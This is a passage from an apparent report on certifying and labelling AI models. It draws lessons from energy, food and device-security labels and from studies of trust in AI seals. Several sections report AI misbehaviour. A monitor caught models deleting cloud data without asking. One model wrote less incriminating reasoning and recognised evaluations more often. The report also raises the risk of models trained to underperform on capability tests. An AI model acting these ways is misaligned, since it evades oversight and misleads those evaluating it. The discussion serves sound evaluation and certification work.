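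Another method predicts what will happen when people ask a model many more questions than were in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) first estimate how likely each test question is to produce the bad behaviour, even if it never did so. The highest of these probabilities tends to rise with the number of questions and, after a suitable transformation, lies close to a straight line against the logarithm of that number. The researchers fit the line to the ten riskiest questions in a small test and extend it to a larger deployment.

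When Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to predict the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings for this task, 34% of the forecasts were too low, and those are the errors that matter most for a safety label. The researchers assume that the deployment questions are the same kind as the test questions and that attackers don't adapt to the model. Both assumptions are doubtful for a public chatbot.

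These results are promising, but they come mostly from short answers, and the importance-sampling studies used small models. A frontier agent may take hundreds of steps and fail in ways that nobody specified beforehand. For now, a certifier should probably print the simple bound and use the forecasts to decide where to test more. A certifier who does print a forecast on the label should mark it as an estimate and state how far off the method has been in checks.

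### Comparing two models

A comparison between two models can be accurate even when the failure rate measured for each is wrong. If a grader misses half of each model's failures, both rates will be too low, but their ratio will be right.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its own employees' coding tasks with both Astra and Sol. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. If the two models were equally likely to be flagged and the flags were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand comparisons. "About half as many flags" is a fair summary, though a rough 95% interval for Astra's rate is 31% to 70% of Sol's.

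A label could honestly say that Astra "received about half as many serious flags" as Sol, but "misbehaves half as often" would require the extra assumption that the monitor was equally good at catching both. The monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information. If the monitor missed more of Astra's misbehaviour than Sol's, the real gap is smaller. Astra also showed signs of recognising the evaluation in 9.6% of the replays, against 2.8% for Sol. The gap in flags remained when OpenAI left out the tasks where either model had shown such signs, which is reassuring about test recognition but doesn't show whether the monitor caught both models' misbehaviour equally well.

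The number of attempts can reverse a ranking. In the tests by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to fewer requests than Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B until the researchers had taken about 1,000 samples per request. After that, Llama responded harmfully to more. A label calling Llama "safer than Qwen" would therefore have been true only for users who made fewer attempts than that.

### A threshold that depends on the budget

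Capability claims raise the same problem with token budgets. Suppose a label states that a model's time horizon on hacking tasks is under 8 hours at an 80% success rate. AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million, so the claim would be true of those models only at the smaller budget.

To find where it stops being true, the certifier has to assume something about the curve between the two points. Geometric interpolation assumes that each doubling of the budget multiplies the horizon by the same amount. With the budget *B* in millions of tokens, the horizon in hours is

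*H*(*B*) = 2 × (*B*/2.5)ᵏ, where *k* = ln 7/ln 20 ≈ 0.65

because the horizon grew 7-fold while the budget grew 20-fold. Setting *H* to 8 gives *B* = 2.5 × 4^(1/0.65), or about 21 million tokens. On this curve, the model has a horizon of about 5 hours at 10 million tokens and 10 hours at 30 million.

The 21 million figure is an estimate from two rounded points, 2 hours and 14 hours. If the true values are between 1.5 and 2.5 hours and between 13.5 and 14.5 hours, the crossing could be anywhere from 18 to 25 million tokens. The shape of the curve matters more. The crossing would be near 11 million tokens if each doubling of tokens added a fixed number of hours, and near 26 million if each extra token added the same amount of time. AISI found that the tokens needed for a task follow a power law in the time it takes a person, which makes the geometric interpolation behind the 21 million figure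 a reasonable guess. A certifier who needs to know where the model crosses 8 hours should test it at 10, 20 and 30 million tokens.

The calculation is still useful because it shows that the promise fails at 50 million tokens under any plausible curve, and criminals can easily afford that many. If a developer tested at 2.5 million tokens and printed "under 8 hours", the label would be misleading even though the test result was true. The label needs to state the token budget next to the number of hours, or give a higher number.

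Even with the budget, readers may take "under 8 hours" as a limit on the tasks the model can complete. But 80% is a success rate, so the model will also complete some longer tasks, less reliably. An attacker who can try ten times may need a much lower success rate than 80%.

### Uncertainty that no interval covers

A confidence interval describes how much a result could vary if the testers repeated the same procedure on new trials. It can account for an unlucky choice of tasks or for randomness in the model's answers, but not for a scaffold that somebody invents next year, because testers have no known population of future methods to sample from.

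A better scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows from 5% to 71%, which shows how large the omission can be. If the original test had included 1,000 independent tasks, its 95% interval would have run from about 4% to 6%. More tasks would have narrowed the interval and made the result look more certain, but it would still have applied only to the old scaffold.

A certifier can still make a judgement about future methods, perhaps from how much scores on similar tests have risen. But this is a forecast of what researchers and attackers will do, and putting "95%" on it would make it look more precise than it is. Someone who is 95% confident in the arithmetic and 70% confident that nobody will find a much better method should be less than 95% confident in the claim.

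For this reason, the assumption belongs in the claim itself, for example as "assuming no method works substantially better than those we tried by December 2026". If it appears only in a technical appendix, most readers will apply the 95% to everything. NIST's advice to disclose assumptions is about statistical models, but the argument for it is at least as strong here. Stating the assumption also lets readers check it. If a security researcher publishes a scaffold that doubles the model's score, anyone who has read the label can see that its claim no longer holds.

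## Choosing a format: what energy and nutrition labels show

Even an accurate claim can leave readers with a false belief, because most of them will only glance at it. The label's format largely determines what they take from that glance. A seal shows only that a product passed, a graded label places it on a scale, a fact panel lists a few measured facts in a table, and a warning marks only products that exceed some limit. Appliances and foods have carried all four for years, and researchers have studied how people responded to them, sometimes using records of more than a million purchases.

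### How the EU's A stopped being the top grade

The European Union's energy label began with a directive in September 1992, according to CLASP's *Evolving the EU Energy Label*. It graded appliances from A (green) to G (red). As appliances improved, so many reached A that the letter hardly helped buyers choose. The EU added classes above A instead of making A harder to earn. Refrigerators got A+ and A++ in 2003, according to *Revising EU energy label*, and a 2010 revision extended the scale to A+++.

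The meaning of an A came to depend on the product. In 2015 it was the best class for a coffee machine, the second best for a television and the fourth best for a freezer. Faure, Guetlein and Schleich (2021) suggest in *Effects of rescaling the EU energy label on household preferences* that some buyers may have mistaken A+ for the top rating.

The new classes also seem to have motivated buyers less. ZEW's *New Power Efficiency Label Released by the EU Is Little Informative* describes research in which the extended scale made customers less willing to pay for efficient appliances and more inclined to choose cheap ones. In memory experiments, people thought of all the plus classes as environmentally friendly and later had trouble recalling which appliance had which class.

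In 2021 the EU began returning to a plain A to G scale with stricter requirements. This fixed the inflated grades but confused people at first. In a survey of 1,054 people in Poland, most did not recognise the new classes, and the same appliances seemed less efficient with the new labels than with the old ones.

### Efficient appliances that use more electricity

The class on the EU label measures efficiency relative to size. For a television, it depends on the power used per square decimetre of screen. Suppose a small television has a screen of 50 square decimetres and uses 1 watt per square decimetre, while a large one has a screen of 100 and uses 0.8 watts per square decimetre. The large one is more efficient and could get a better class. But it draws 80 watts rather than 50, so at four hours a day it uses about 117 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year, compared with 73 for the small one.

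The label also gives the yearly consumption in kWh, so a careful reader can avoid the mistake. But earlier experiments by Waechter and colleagues found that people tended to judge consumption from the class. An excellent class could even make freezers in general seem energy-friendly. The researchers call this the energy-efficiency fallacy.

In *Desired and Undesired Effects of Energy Labels*, Waechter, Sütterlin and Siegrist (2015) studied the effect of energy labels by tracking the eye movements of 117 people in Switzerland as they chose a television and a freezer, each from four models. Everyone saw a table of product facts, and about half also saw the EU labels. Some chose for themselves, while others chose for somebody who wanted to use as little energy as possible.

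Without the label, people choosing a television for someone who wanted to save energy sensibly looked more at consumption (14% of their glances) than at efficiency class (8%). The label roughly doubled the share of glances at efficiency class, to 17%, without reducing the share at consumption, which was 16%. It did not significantly change what people chose, but with only four products per task, the study could not show how often the fallacy leads to a bad purchase.

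FAU's *EU-Energielabel* (2023) describes a later experiment that tested choices more directly. For his master's thesis at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, Stefan Kolb asked people to choose between two appliances, one with a better efficiency class and the other with lower consumption. With the real EU label, 39% chose the one that used less electricity. When he reduced the class to a plain letter and put consumption on the coloured scale instead, 78% did.

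Some people may have had good reasons to prefer the more efficient appliance. But when Kolb told participants to save energy, 96% chose correctly with the redesigned label, compared with 63% to 65% with the original and two other designs.

The unit on a label affects how well people understand it. In interviews for the UK government's *Exploring the effect of energy labels on consumer shopping decisions*, many people said they understood the A to G scale but found the kWh figure confusing. A running cost in money is easier to understand, and it can change what people choose. *Consumer Inattention, Heuristic Thinking and the Role of Energy Labels*, by Andor, Gerster and Sommer, reports an experiment with about 5,000 households in which people chose efficient appliances more often when the EU label also showed the yearly running cost.

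### Buyers who relied on the Energy Star seal

American refrigerators carry a yellow fact panel called EnergyGuide, which gives yearly electricity use and an estimated running cost. Efficient models can also carry Energy Star, a seal with no figures. A buyer who relies on the seal ignores more exact information on the same appliance.

Houde (2018), in *How consumers respond to product certification and the value of energy information*, estimated how many people do this from about 137,000 purchases at a large US retailer between 2008 and 2011. In April 2008, Energy Star raised the saving it required from 15% below the legal maximum consumption to 20%, and 1,278 of the 2,524 refrigerator models on the US market lost the seal. Houde could therefore compare sales of the same refrigerator in the same shop with the seal and later without it. Any change in its popularity that prices and other factors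 could not explain was probably due to the seal.

Houde used differences in electricity prices between regions in a similar way to identify buyers who cared about running costs. His model sorts buyers into three groups:

| Household income | Relied on energy cost | Relied on the seal | Used neither | What the seal was worth to those who relied on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 34% | 21% | 45% | $163 |
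| $50,000 to $100,000 | 50% | 10% | 41% | $422 |
| $100,000 or more | 56% | 17% | 27% | $430 |

The dollar values are in addition to what buyers expected to save on electricity. In 2008, refrigerators with the seal used an average of 68 kWh a year less than those without it. At the average electricity price, that saves about $8 a year, or $140 over 18 years. Buyers who relied on the seal would have paid more than another $140 for the seal itself.

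These buyers may have enjoyed owning something green or assumed that a certified refrigerator was better made. Houde's data don't show which explanation is right. Nobody asked the buyers what they had read, so the percentages depend on the assumption that each buyer fits one of the three groups.

Houde also simulated the same market without the seal. More buyers then used the detailed energy information, and the average buyer was better off by a few dollars. The gain was small partly because manufacturers had already designed their refrigerators around the seal's requirement, so the models differed little. In calculating the gain, Houde treated the extra value people placed on the seal as a mistake. If they really enjoyed owning a certified refrigerator, removing the seal would have taken that enjoyment away.

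The halo effect is the tendency for one good quality to improve a reader's opinion of everything else. A food claim such as "low fat" can make the whole product seem healthier, although the claim doesn't cover sugar or salt. Waechter and colleagues describe a similar result for cars. People judged a Prius driver's behaviour more energy-friendly than an SUV driver's, even though the SUV driver had covered a much shorter distance and used less fuel.

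### Four food labels in 60 supermarkets

Food researchers have directly compared a seal, a grade and a more detailed label. *Impact of Different Front-of-Pack Nutrition Labels on Consumer Purchasing Intentions* reports an online trial with 11,981 participants in which a lower score meant a healthier shopping cart. The average score was 9.34 without a label, 8.99 with a green tick, 8.97 with traffic lights for separate nutrients and 8.72 with a five-colour grade. The tick worked about as well as the traffic lights, although it gave much less information.

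These were only intentions to buy. In *Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases*, Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues (2020) tested four labels competing for French government approval in ordinary shops. For ten weeks in 2016, each label appeared on products in ten randomly chosen supermarkets, while 20 others had no new labels. Research assistants printed more than 1.9 million stickers for 1,266 breads, pastries, canned meals and fresh prepared foods. The researchers compared loyalty-card purchases in the last six weeks of the trial with those in the same weeks of 2015.

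Nutri-Score grades a food from A to E. SENS also gives an overall rating, with one of four coloured symbols and advice on how often to eat the food. Nutri-Couleurs lists energy, fat, sugars and salt separately and colours each like a traffic light. Nutri-Repère gives the same figures with plain blue bars. In the last two columns below, a more negative number means a healthier basket.

| Label | Shoppers who noticed labels | Ranked three foods correctly, before and during the trial | Change in basket score, laboratory | Change in basket score, supermarkets |
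|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nutri-Score | 48% | 56% → 89% | −2.65 | −0.14 |
| SENS | 46% | 65% → 79% | −0.81 | −0.06 |
| Nutri-Couleurs | 31% | 61% → 28% | −1.40 | −0.12 |
| Nutri-Repère | 37% | 61% → 21% | −1.02 | −0.02 |

Before the trial, shoppers ranked the foods using the nutrition table on the back of the pack. Guessing gives the right order one time in six, or 17%, so people using Nutri-Repère did little better than chance. The label can show that one pizza has less salt and another has less sugar, but shoppers still have to decide which matters more.

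The ranking test somewhat favoured Nutri-Score, because its grades and the "correct" order both came from the same British formula for nutritional quality. Someone who gives salt more weight than the formula does might reasonably choose a different order. Easier ranking also didn't guarantee healthier shopping, since Nutri-Couleurs made ranking much harder than SENS did but had a larger estimated effect on what people put in their baskets.

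Nutri-Score raised purchases of the healthiest third of products by 14% but did not significantly reduce purchases of the least healthy third. The average basket improved by 2.5%, which was not statistically significant at the 5% level. The other three labels had smaller effects on the basket, and none was significant.

The laboratory results come from an experiment by Crosetto and colleagues, in which participants chose food from a catalogue and had to buy some of what they chose. The effects in supermarkets were on average 17 times smaller. Participants in the laboratory saw the catalogue without labels, then a few minutes later with a label on every product, and they knew that researchers were watching. Nutri-Score still ranked first and Nutri-Couleurs second in both settings. A laboratory test may therefore be a reasonable way to choose between draft labels but a poor way to predict how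 large the chosen label's effect will be.

In a meta-analysis summarised by Dubois and colleagues, Ikonen and colleagues found that most front-of-pack labels help people identify healthier products but have smaller and less consistent effects on what people do. The correlation with choosing a healthier option was 0.08 for labels that list nutrients and 0.02 for summary labels, so both account for less than 1% of the variation in choices. The effects on how much people ate were even smaller and not statistically significant.

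### Warnings, and producers who aim at the threshold

Nutri-Score increased purchases of the best products without discouraging purchases of the worst. Warning labels take the opposite approach, marking unhealthy products and leaving healthier ones unmarked. Since 2016, Chile has required black octagons on packaged foods high in calories, sugar, sodium or saturated fat.

After the law took effect, Chileans bought fewer of the drinks that had to carry warnings. But the same law restricted advertising to children and banned sales of these products in schools, so the drop can't be attributed to the octagonal labels alone.

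Some manufacturers responded by changing their recipes just enough to avoid an octagonal warning. If the limit is 10 grams of sugar per 100 grams, a cereal with 10.5 grams needs a warning and one with 9.9 does not, though eating the second would not make a child noticeably healthier. A manufacturer might leave a cereal with 30 grams unchanged, because a small reduction would not remove the warning.

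Seals and grades have the same effect. *Bunching with the Stars* (Houde, 2013) found that appliance makers offered many models that just met the Energy Star requirement and charged extra for them. *Leveraging the motivational effects of labels* (Comerford, Moro and colleagues, 2021) reports that home sellers are more willing to pay for insulation and similar work if it will lift the property into a higher energy class.

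A label's main benefit can be that it leads manufacturers to improve their products. Someone who never looks at a cereal box still eats less sugar if the manufacturer uses less. Dubois and colleagues did not study changes in recipes, and their trial was too short for many to happen, so its 2.5% figure may understate what a permanent label would achieve. But if the label's threshold is too easy to meet, producers will do just enough to qualify, and the label will reward products that barely meet a poor standard.

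### Using the four formats for AI models

The best format depends on the claim being made about a model. This table matches each format with a claim it could express and the mistake readers would most likely make.

| Format | What readers did with it | Suitable claim about a model | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal | Paid extra for it, sometimes instead of using the figures | A certifier followed a published test procedure | The model is safe in every way |
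| Graded label | Ranked foods easily, but bought more of the best without clearly avoiding the worst | One model's safeguards did better than another's in the same test | A good grade means little total risk |
| Warning | Bought fewer of the drinks that carried it, though other rules also applied | Testers got the model to do something dangerous | A model without a warning is harmless |
| Fact panel | Often ignored it or struggled to combine its figures | The version, test effort, date and failure rate | One good figure represents all the others |

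The energy-efficiency fallacy has a close equivalent in AI. Suppose one model answers 1% of requests for help with hacking and another answers 2%. The first would earn the better grade for its safeguards. But if it is far more capable at hacking, its few answers could cause more damage, just as a large television with a good efficiency class can use more electricity than a small one. A label that grades safeguards should therefore state how capable the model is without them, at least as prominently as the grade.

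AILuminate's middle grades are also relative, so a reader who sees "Good" may assume that the chatbot gave hardly any unacceptable answers. The label should print the number of unacceptable answers next to the grade. Grades also need a date or version number, so a buyer doesn't compare an A from an old test with a B from a stricter one.

Kolb's experiment suggests using the colours and largest type for the fact that matters most to the decision. That fact should also be in units readers know. Few people know how much 50 million tokens is, but they can tell from "each attempt cost the testers about $10" that a criminal could afford many attempts.

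A seal should state any limit that would change a buyer's decision, because some buyers will not read a fact panel beneath it. For example, it could read "Hacking tests only, December 2026" instead of "AI Safety Tested". Even then, the halo effect may lead some readers to assume the model also gives good medical advice.

Before printing the label, the certifier should test two or three designs on people who would use it, by giving them a choice with a right answer, as Kolb did. It should expect a much smaller effect on real purchases than in the test. The ratio of 17 came from food in France and won't apply exactly to AI models, but there is little reason to think busy software buyers read labels as carefully as volunteers in an experiment.

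### What does not carry over

Energy use and sugar content can be measured directly, while tests of a model's capability give only a lower bound on what it can do. A green "low" rating for hacking capability would look like an energy class but would rest on much weaker evidence.

Warnings about capabilities are therefore easier to justify than seals or favourable grades. If testers got a model to break into a realistic network, a warning that says so will stay true even as testing methods improve. But testers with a better scaffold could show next month that a seal for harmlessness was wrong.

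The weakness of a warning label is that readers also draw conclusions when it is absent. A Chilean cereal without an octagon is within the limits, assuming the manufacturer follows the law. A model without a warning might lack the capability, or the testers might have missed it, or nobody might have looked. The label therefore needs to distinguish "not found after 200 hours of expert testing" from "not tested".

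In the French trial, the new labels had no significant effect on sales of products that didn't carry them. This is mildly reassuring for small AI developers who can't afford certification. It also means buyers may not put much pressure on companies that avoid certification.

AI developers may also respond to a threshold differently from food manufacturers. A manufacturer that removes sugar from a cereal to avoid a warning has changed the product. A developer could get under a capability threshold without making the model any less dangerous, by training it to do badly on the test or by testing it with a small token budget. A certifier therefore has to check for hidden skills before accepting that a lower score reflects a real loss of capability.

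Finally, a shopper who ignores a food label mostly harms their own health, and one who ignores an energy label pays a higher bill, but the victims of a model's hacking ability are usually strangers to the person who chose the model. A buyer may understand a warning about hacking and still choose the model because it writes better software. A criminal might choose it because of the warning. For such dangers, a label may do more good by influencing developers, or organisations that set conditions for what they buy, than by changing individual users' choices.

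## What consumers infer from security labels and AI seals

The security of an internet-connected camera is harder to certify than a refrigerator's electricity use, which nobody is trying to increase and which will be about the same in three years. Attackers look for flaws that the testers missed and share what they find, so a camera that was secure when it left the factory can become easy to break into without changing. Security labels are therefore the closest precedent for a label on an AI model.

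### Singapore's four levels and the US Cyber Trust Mark

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency launched its Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme in 2020. Devices receive one to four stars, and each level adds a requirement to those of the levels below it.

| Level | What it adds | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic protections, such as unique default passwords and software updates | The developer makes a declaration to the agency |
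| 2 | Evidence that the developer considered security throughout the design | The developer makes a declaration to the agency |
| 3 | A scan of the device's software for known weaknesses | An approved laboratory |
| 4 | Attempts to break into the device | An approved laboratory |

The stars show how much checking a device has had, which is not quite the same as how secure it is. A one-star camera might withstand every attack in the level 4 test, but no laboratory has had to test it. A shopper who reads the stars like hotel stars could easily miss this difference. Four stars mean only that the device resisted the attacks the laboratory used. To allow for ageing, the scheme limits each label to the period in which the developer supplies security updates, up to three years.

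The United States chose a single pass mark, the Cyber Trust Mark, under rules the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted in March 2024. Makers can voluntarily apply for the shield, which attests that a consumer device meets baseline security criteria. Shoppers can scan a QR code beside it for details such as how long the maker will supply updates.

UL Solutions was going to run the programme but withdrew in December 2025, after the FCC began investigating the company's ties to China. The mark had not yet reached any products, so most research on how buyers respond to security labels relies on interviews and hypothetical choices.

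### What device buyers do with security information

Many buyers of connected devices never look for security information. In *SAFER* (2020), Pardis Emami-Naeini and colleagues interviewed 24 people who had bought such devices. Most had not considered security or privacy when choosing one, although some began to worry after seeing media reports. Those who had looked for this information before buying said it was difficult or impossible to find.

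People seem to value security information when a label provides it. *The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice* (Johnson, Blythe and colleagues, 2020) tested labels for everyday devices with an internet connection, known as the "internet of things" or IoT. It used a discrete choice experiment, in which participants choose between imaginary products that differ in price, features and label. Researchers use these choices to calculate how much extra people would pay for each feature. Participants were more likely to choose a device with a label than one without, unless the label implied weak security. They would generally pay most for better functions, but with two of the labels they would pay as much for security.

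Johnson and colleagues also concluded from participants' written comments that the labels did not create a false sense of security. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because people who believe that a labelled camera cannot be hacked won't describe their belief as false. To detect that belief, researchers have to ask participants what they think the label guarantees.

Emami-Naeini's group has also studied which facts a label should include. *Caveat (IoT) Emptor* (2023) lists 47 important factors, drawn from interviews and surveys. Because these would not fit on a box, the researchers proposed a layered label, with a short version on the package and the rest in a second layer. They then asked 1,371 people how particular facts affected their perception of risk and their willingness to buy. People generally saw more risk where the designers intended them to, for example when a maker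 would sell their data. But a lower perceived risk did not always make them more willing to buy, sometimes because the safer option sounded inconvenient.

People's opinions about labels can also change once they use them. *Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels* (Caven, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested four designs on 500 people choosing light bulbs, cameras and thermostats. At first, participants expected the labels with the most information to help them most. After comparing products, they came to prefer designs that took less effort to read. A certifier who only asks people which draft label they like may therefore choose one that shoppers won't use.

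### When the label itself is wrong

Apple has required privacy labels in its App Store since December 2020, and developers fill them in themselves. In 2022, Konrad Kollnig and colleagues at the University of Oxford compared the labels with the apps' code and the data they sent. Most of the apps labeled as collecting no data contained tracking software, and most contacted a known tracking company the first time they ran.

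A user who chose one of these apps for its privacy could have understood the label and would still have been misled. Testing how well people understand a label can't correct a false claim, so someone has to check the claim first.

Buyers seem to discount self-certification when they know about it. *How to Certify AI* (Kahdan, Stead and Salge, 2024) found that the choice of certifying organisation most influenced how trustworthy people thought an AI system was, while self-certification had a negligible effect. For high-risk uses, people trusted a certificate for the application more than one for the developer's processes or management system.

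### AI seals that raised trust

For *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski, Benk and colleagues interviewed 12 people in Switzerland and surveyed another 302, a sample representative of the Swiss population by age and gender. Each survey participant chose one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as route planning. They rated their trust in each from 0 to 100, read about a certification label, and then rated the same AI again, knowing it had the label.

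Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the AI rose by 8 and 5 points, respectively. The study had no control group that gave two ratings without seeing a label. Some participants may also have guessed that the researchers expected a higher second rating.

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided the second problem by comparing separate groups. In their first experiment, 128 people imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI system to screen applications, and half saw a label for "trustworthy AI". The label raised trust by 0.8 to 1 point on a seven-point scale. In a second experiment with 232 people, the same label raised trust by 1.5 to 2.1 points. Both groups came from social media and direct messages, so the third experiment, with a representative British sample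 of 846, is probably the best guide. The label raised trust there by about 0.8 to 1 point.

The second experiment also included a version of the label that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI without giving a test result for any of them. This version raised trust by about another half a point, which suggests that a label can gain credibility just by listing principles.

De Almeida and colleagues measured trust in the hiring system's competence and trust in its goodwill and integrity. The questions about goodwill and integrity included whether the system cared about the applicant's well-being. No audit could establish that, yet the label raised the overall score for this kind of trust as well.

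A graded label can lower trust as well as raise it. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants with either no label or a traffic-light label for low, intermediate or high trustworthiness. Trust, intention to use the product and the price people would pay all rose with the rated level. People rated unlabeled products about the same as those labeled intermediate.

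De Almeida and colleagues found that seeing a labelled system reduced trust in an unlabelled one. Pfeuffer's result probably differs because de Almeida's participants read that the second system had "not received a certification label", while Pfeuffer's saw no such statement. Without that statement, people may assume that a product is average, which is generous if nobody has tested the model.

### AI seals that made no difference

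Other experiments found little or no effect. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not change people's trust in AI systems, except among participants who trusted the organisation that issued the seal. Participants most wanted seals for formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a system has a certain property for every possible input, but this was also the kind they understood least.

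Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, tested the same idea with a hypothetical investment. They asked 520 people in Germany to suppose they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest any part of it. One group had a human adviser. The other three had an AI program called FinBot, described with no quality check, with a certificate from the well-known German testing organisation TÜV, or with a mathematical proof that it followed clients' preferences.

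| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | How well people thought they understood it (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinBot, no check | 3.16 | 2.95 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, certified | 3.06 | 3.16 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| FinBot, verified | 3.04 | 3.30 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human | 3.27 | 3.25 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

The paper's full title asks whether verification is "irrelevant" for trust "yet decisive" for investment. The data support only the first half. The three FinBot groups did not differ significantly in trust or in the amount invested. The average investment was about €4,300 higher with verification, but the groups were small and the answers varied widely, so a rough 95% interval runs from €3,000 less to €12,000 more. The €15,000 gap between the medians is weak evidence, because many people chose round numbers and a few different answers could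 move a median a long way. Tausch and colleagues suggest that seals might affect behaviour unconsciously, which is possible but not shown by this experiment.

The clearest effect of verification was that people thought they understood FinBot better. The researchers see this as a benefit, but participants had learned almost nothing about how FinBot chose investments. The questions also measured only their confidence in their understanding, not whether it was correct. A seal that makes people feel better informed than they are could create false assurance even if their stated trust stays the same.

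At the end, participants learned that their investment had either gained 10% or lost 3% a year. The outcome affected trust far more than any seal did, even though participants were told that market conditions were partly responsible. Good results can apparently outweigh a certificate, which is a concern for AI models whose serious failures are rare.

### Why the findings disagree

The groups in the FinBot experiment had about 130 people each, enough to easily detect an effect as large as the one de Almeida and colleagues found, so the difference in results is unlikely to be due to chance. The wording of the labels is a better explanation. De Almeida's participants read that the label was for "trustworthy AI" and, in the third experiment, that experts had verified the system against European criteria. They then rated how trustworthy the system was, so their ratings partly measured whether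 they had read and believed the label.

Tausch's participants read that the certificate covered standards and processes but did not ensure that FinBot worked correctly. If that sentence is why their trust didn't rise, it conveyed the certificate's limits, which is what a drafter should want from a label that makes a narrow claim. But the experiment had no version without the sentence, so nobody has isolated its effect.

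Wischnewski and colleagues found that trust in the certifier matters too. But a famous name isn't always enough, since TÜV's name made no clear difference. Another theory is that seals mainly help systems that people trust only moderately. Scharowski's results fit this theory, because trust started lower and rose more for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones. De Almeida and colleagues, however, found no significant difference between high and low stakes.

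The disagreement matters less to a drafter than it might seem, because all of these experiments used imaginary systems or scenarios, so nobody can tell whether the extra trust was deserved. A label that raises trust by 9 points could be a success if the model was well tested and a serious problem if it was poorly tested.

One experiment did let people use a system that could fail. According to OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a software vendor's summary of the research, 644 people used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. Before they started, certification raised trust from 3.19 to 3.53 and lowered vigilance from 3.87 to 3.67. After they used the system, its reliability mattered much more than the certificate, and an unreliable system disappointed people more if it was certified. But certification also helped people follow the unreliable system's advice when the advice was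 correct, so it did not simply make them careless.

### What readers think a seal guarantees

Early research on shopping websites found a large mismatch between what a seal covered and what buyers inferred. Tausch and colleagues describe a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor of WebTrust, a seal that accountants awarded for a site's business and security practices. Shoppers who saw the seal expected better products, which Houston and Taylor called an expectation gap.

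Scharowski and colleagues found similar gaps in their interviews. Their label covered security, data protection, reliability and "fair user interaction". Of the 12 interviewees, 11 indicated that the official definition of security matched what they had in mind, but only two did so for fair user interaction, which included equal treatment and no price discrimination based on users' data. Some interviewees also pointed out that the label didn't cover accuracy, and worried that it could lead to "blind trust".

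Technical readers misread labels too. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) showed 16 practitioners labels modelled on the EU energy label for two image-recognition models. The labels covered accuracy, energy use, speed and robustness, but not safety. Eleven of the 16 rated themselves as AI engineers or experts. The practitioners liked how quickly they could compare models, but many found parts of the labels confusing. One interviewee thought robustness meant that the model rarely made things up, when it meant that small, deliberate changes to an image would not fool the model. Others could not tell how the overall grade combined the separate figures, or what a green rating meant for them.

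Many of Fischer's interviewees wanted an independent body to issue the labels but struggled to name one, and nearly half worried about bias or bribery. The researchers recruited mostly through their own networks, so the interviews are better for finding possible misreadings than for estimating how common they are.

### Testing a draft label

A certifier can measure the expectation gap before releasing a label. Suppose experts spent 200 hours trying to get a model to break into a test network and failed, and the certifier plans to put the seal "Hacking tests only, December 2026" on the model. It recruits 400 people similar to those who will choose the model, then shows half of them a product page with the seal and the other half the same page without it.

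After a realistic amount of time, perhaps ten seconds, the testers take the page away and ask what, if anything, someone has checked about this model. This open question should come first, because a list of possible answers would give people ideas. Participants then mark each of these statements as true, false or impossible to tell:

| Statement | Does the evidence support it? |
|---|---|
| Experts tried to get this model to break into a network | Yes |
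| This model cannot break into a network | No |
| Later versions of this model have passed the same tests | No |
| This model gives accurate medical advice | No |
| A government agency has approved this model | No |

Anyone who marks an unsupported statement as true has inferred too much. Some people will do this even without seeing the seal, so a comparison group without it is necessary. Pfeuffer notes that people often assume, without good reason, that AI products already have safeguards.

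Suppose 70 of the 200 people who saw the seal (35%) believe at least one unsupported statement, compared with 30 of the 200 who did not see it (15%). The seal appears to have misled an extra 20% of readers, with a 95% interval of roughly 12 to 28 percentage points. The certifier can also see from the answers which statement people wrongly believed. If most of the errors are about medical advice, the certifier might add "Other uses not tested" to the seal and repeat the test with new participants, since the first group now knows what the test is about.

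The certifier should decide in advance how many errors it will accept, and be strictest about the most dangerous ones. If it wants 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of such readers believe the model cannot break into a network, at most 12 of the 200 people who see the seal can mark that statement as true.

The test should also cover what people would do next, such as whether they would run a trial before connecting the model to customer records. Some readers may answer every question about the seal correctly and still skip the trial. If people who see the seal are more likely to skip the trial than people who don't, the seal may be causing harm that the true-or-false questions don't detect.

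No published study appears to have measured how often readers draw these mistaken inferences from a label on a frontier model. The experiments on AI seals used products with fairly narrow uses, such as hiring software, smart fridges and investment programs. A frontier model can write software, discuss an illness and search for security flaws, so readers could read many more assurances into a vague seal. Tausch and colleagues paid each participant about €3. At that rate, paying 400 readers for a first test would cost roughly €1,200, a tiny fraction of the price of an audit.

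## What procurers do with certificates

The people in those experiments were mostly choosing for themselves, whereas a procurer buys for an organisation. The purchase is governed by a contract, so the seller can lose money if what it promised turns out to be false. Before signing, the seller often has to fill in a long security questionnaire. The procurer may have to justify the choice to a board, an auditor or a losing bidder, and sometimes a rule excludes any product without a particular certificate.

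All this gives a procurer far more power than a shopper has to find out what a certificate covers, but it can also make the procurer less curious. If a certified product fails, the officer who bought it can point to the certificate in their defence, and this works almost as well if they never read the details.

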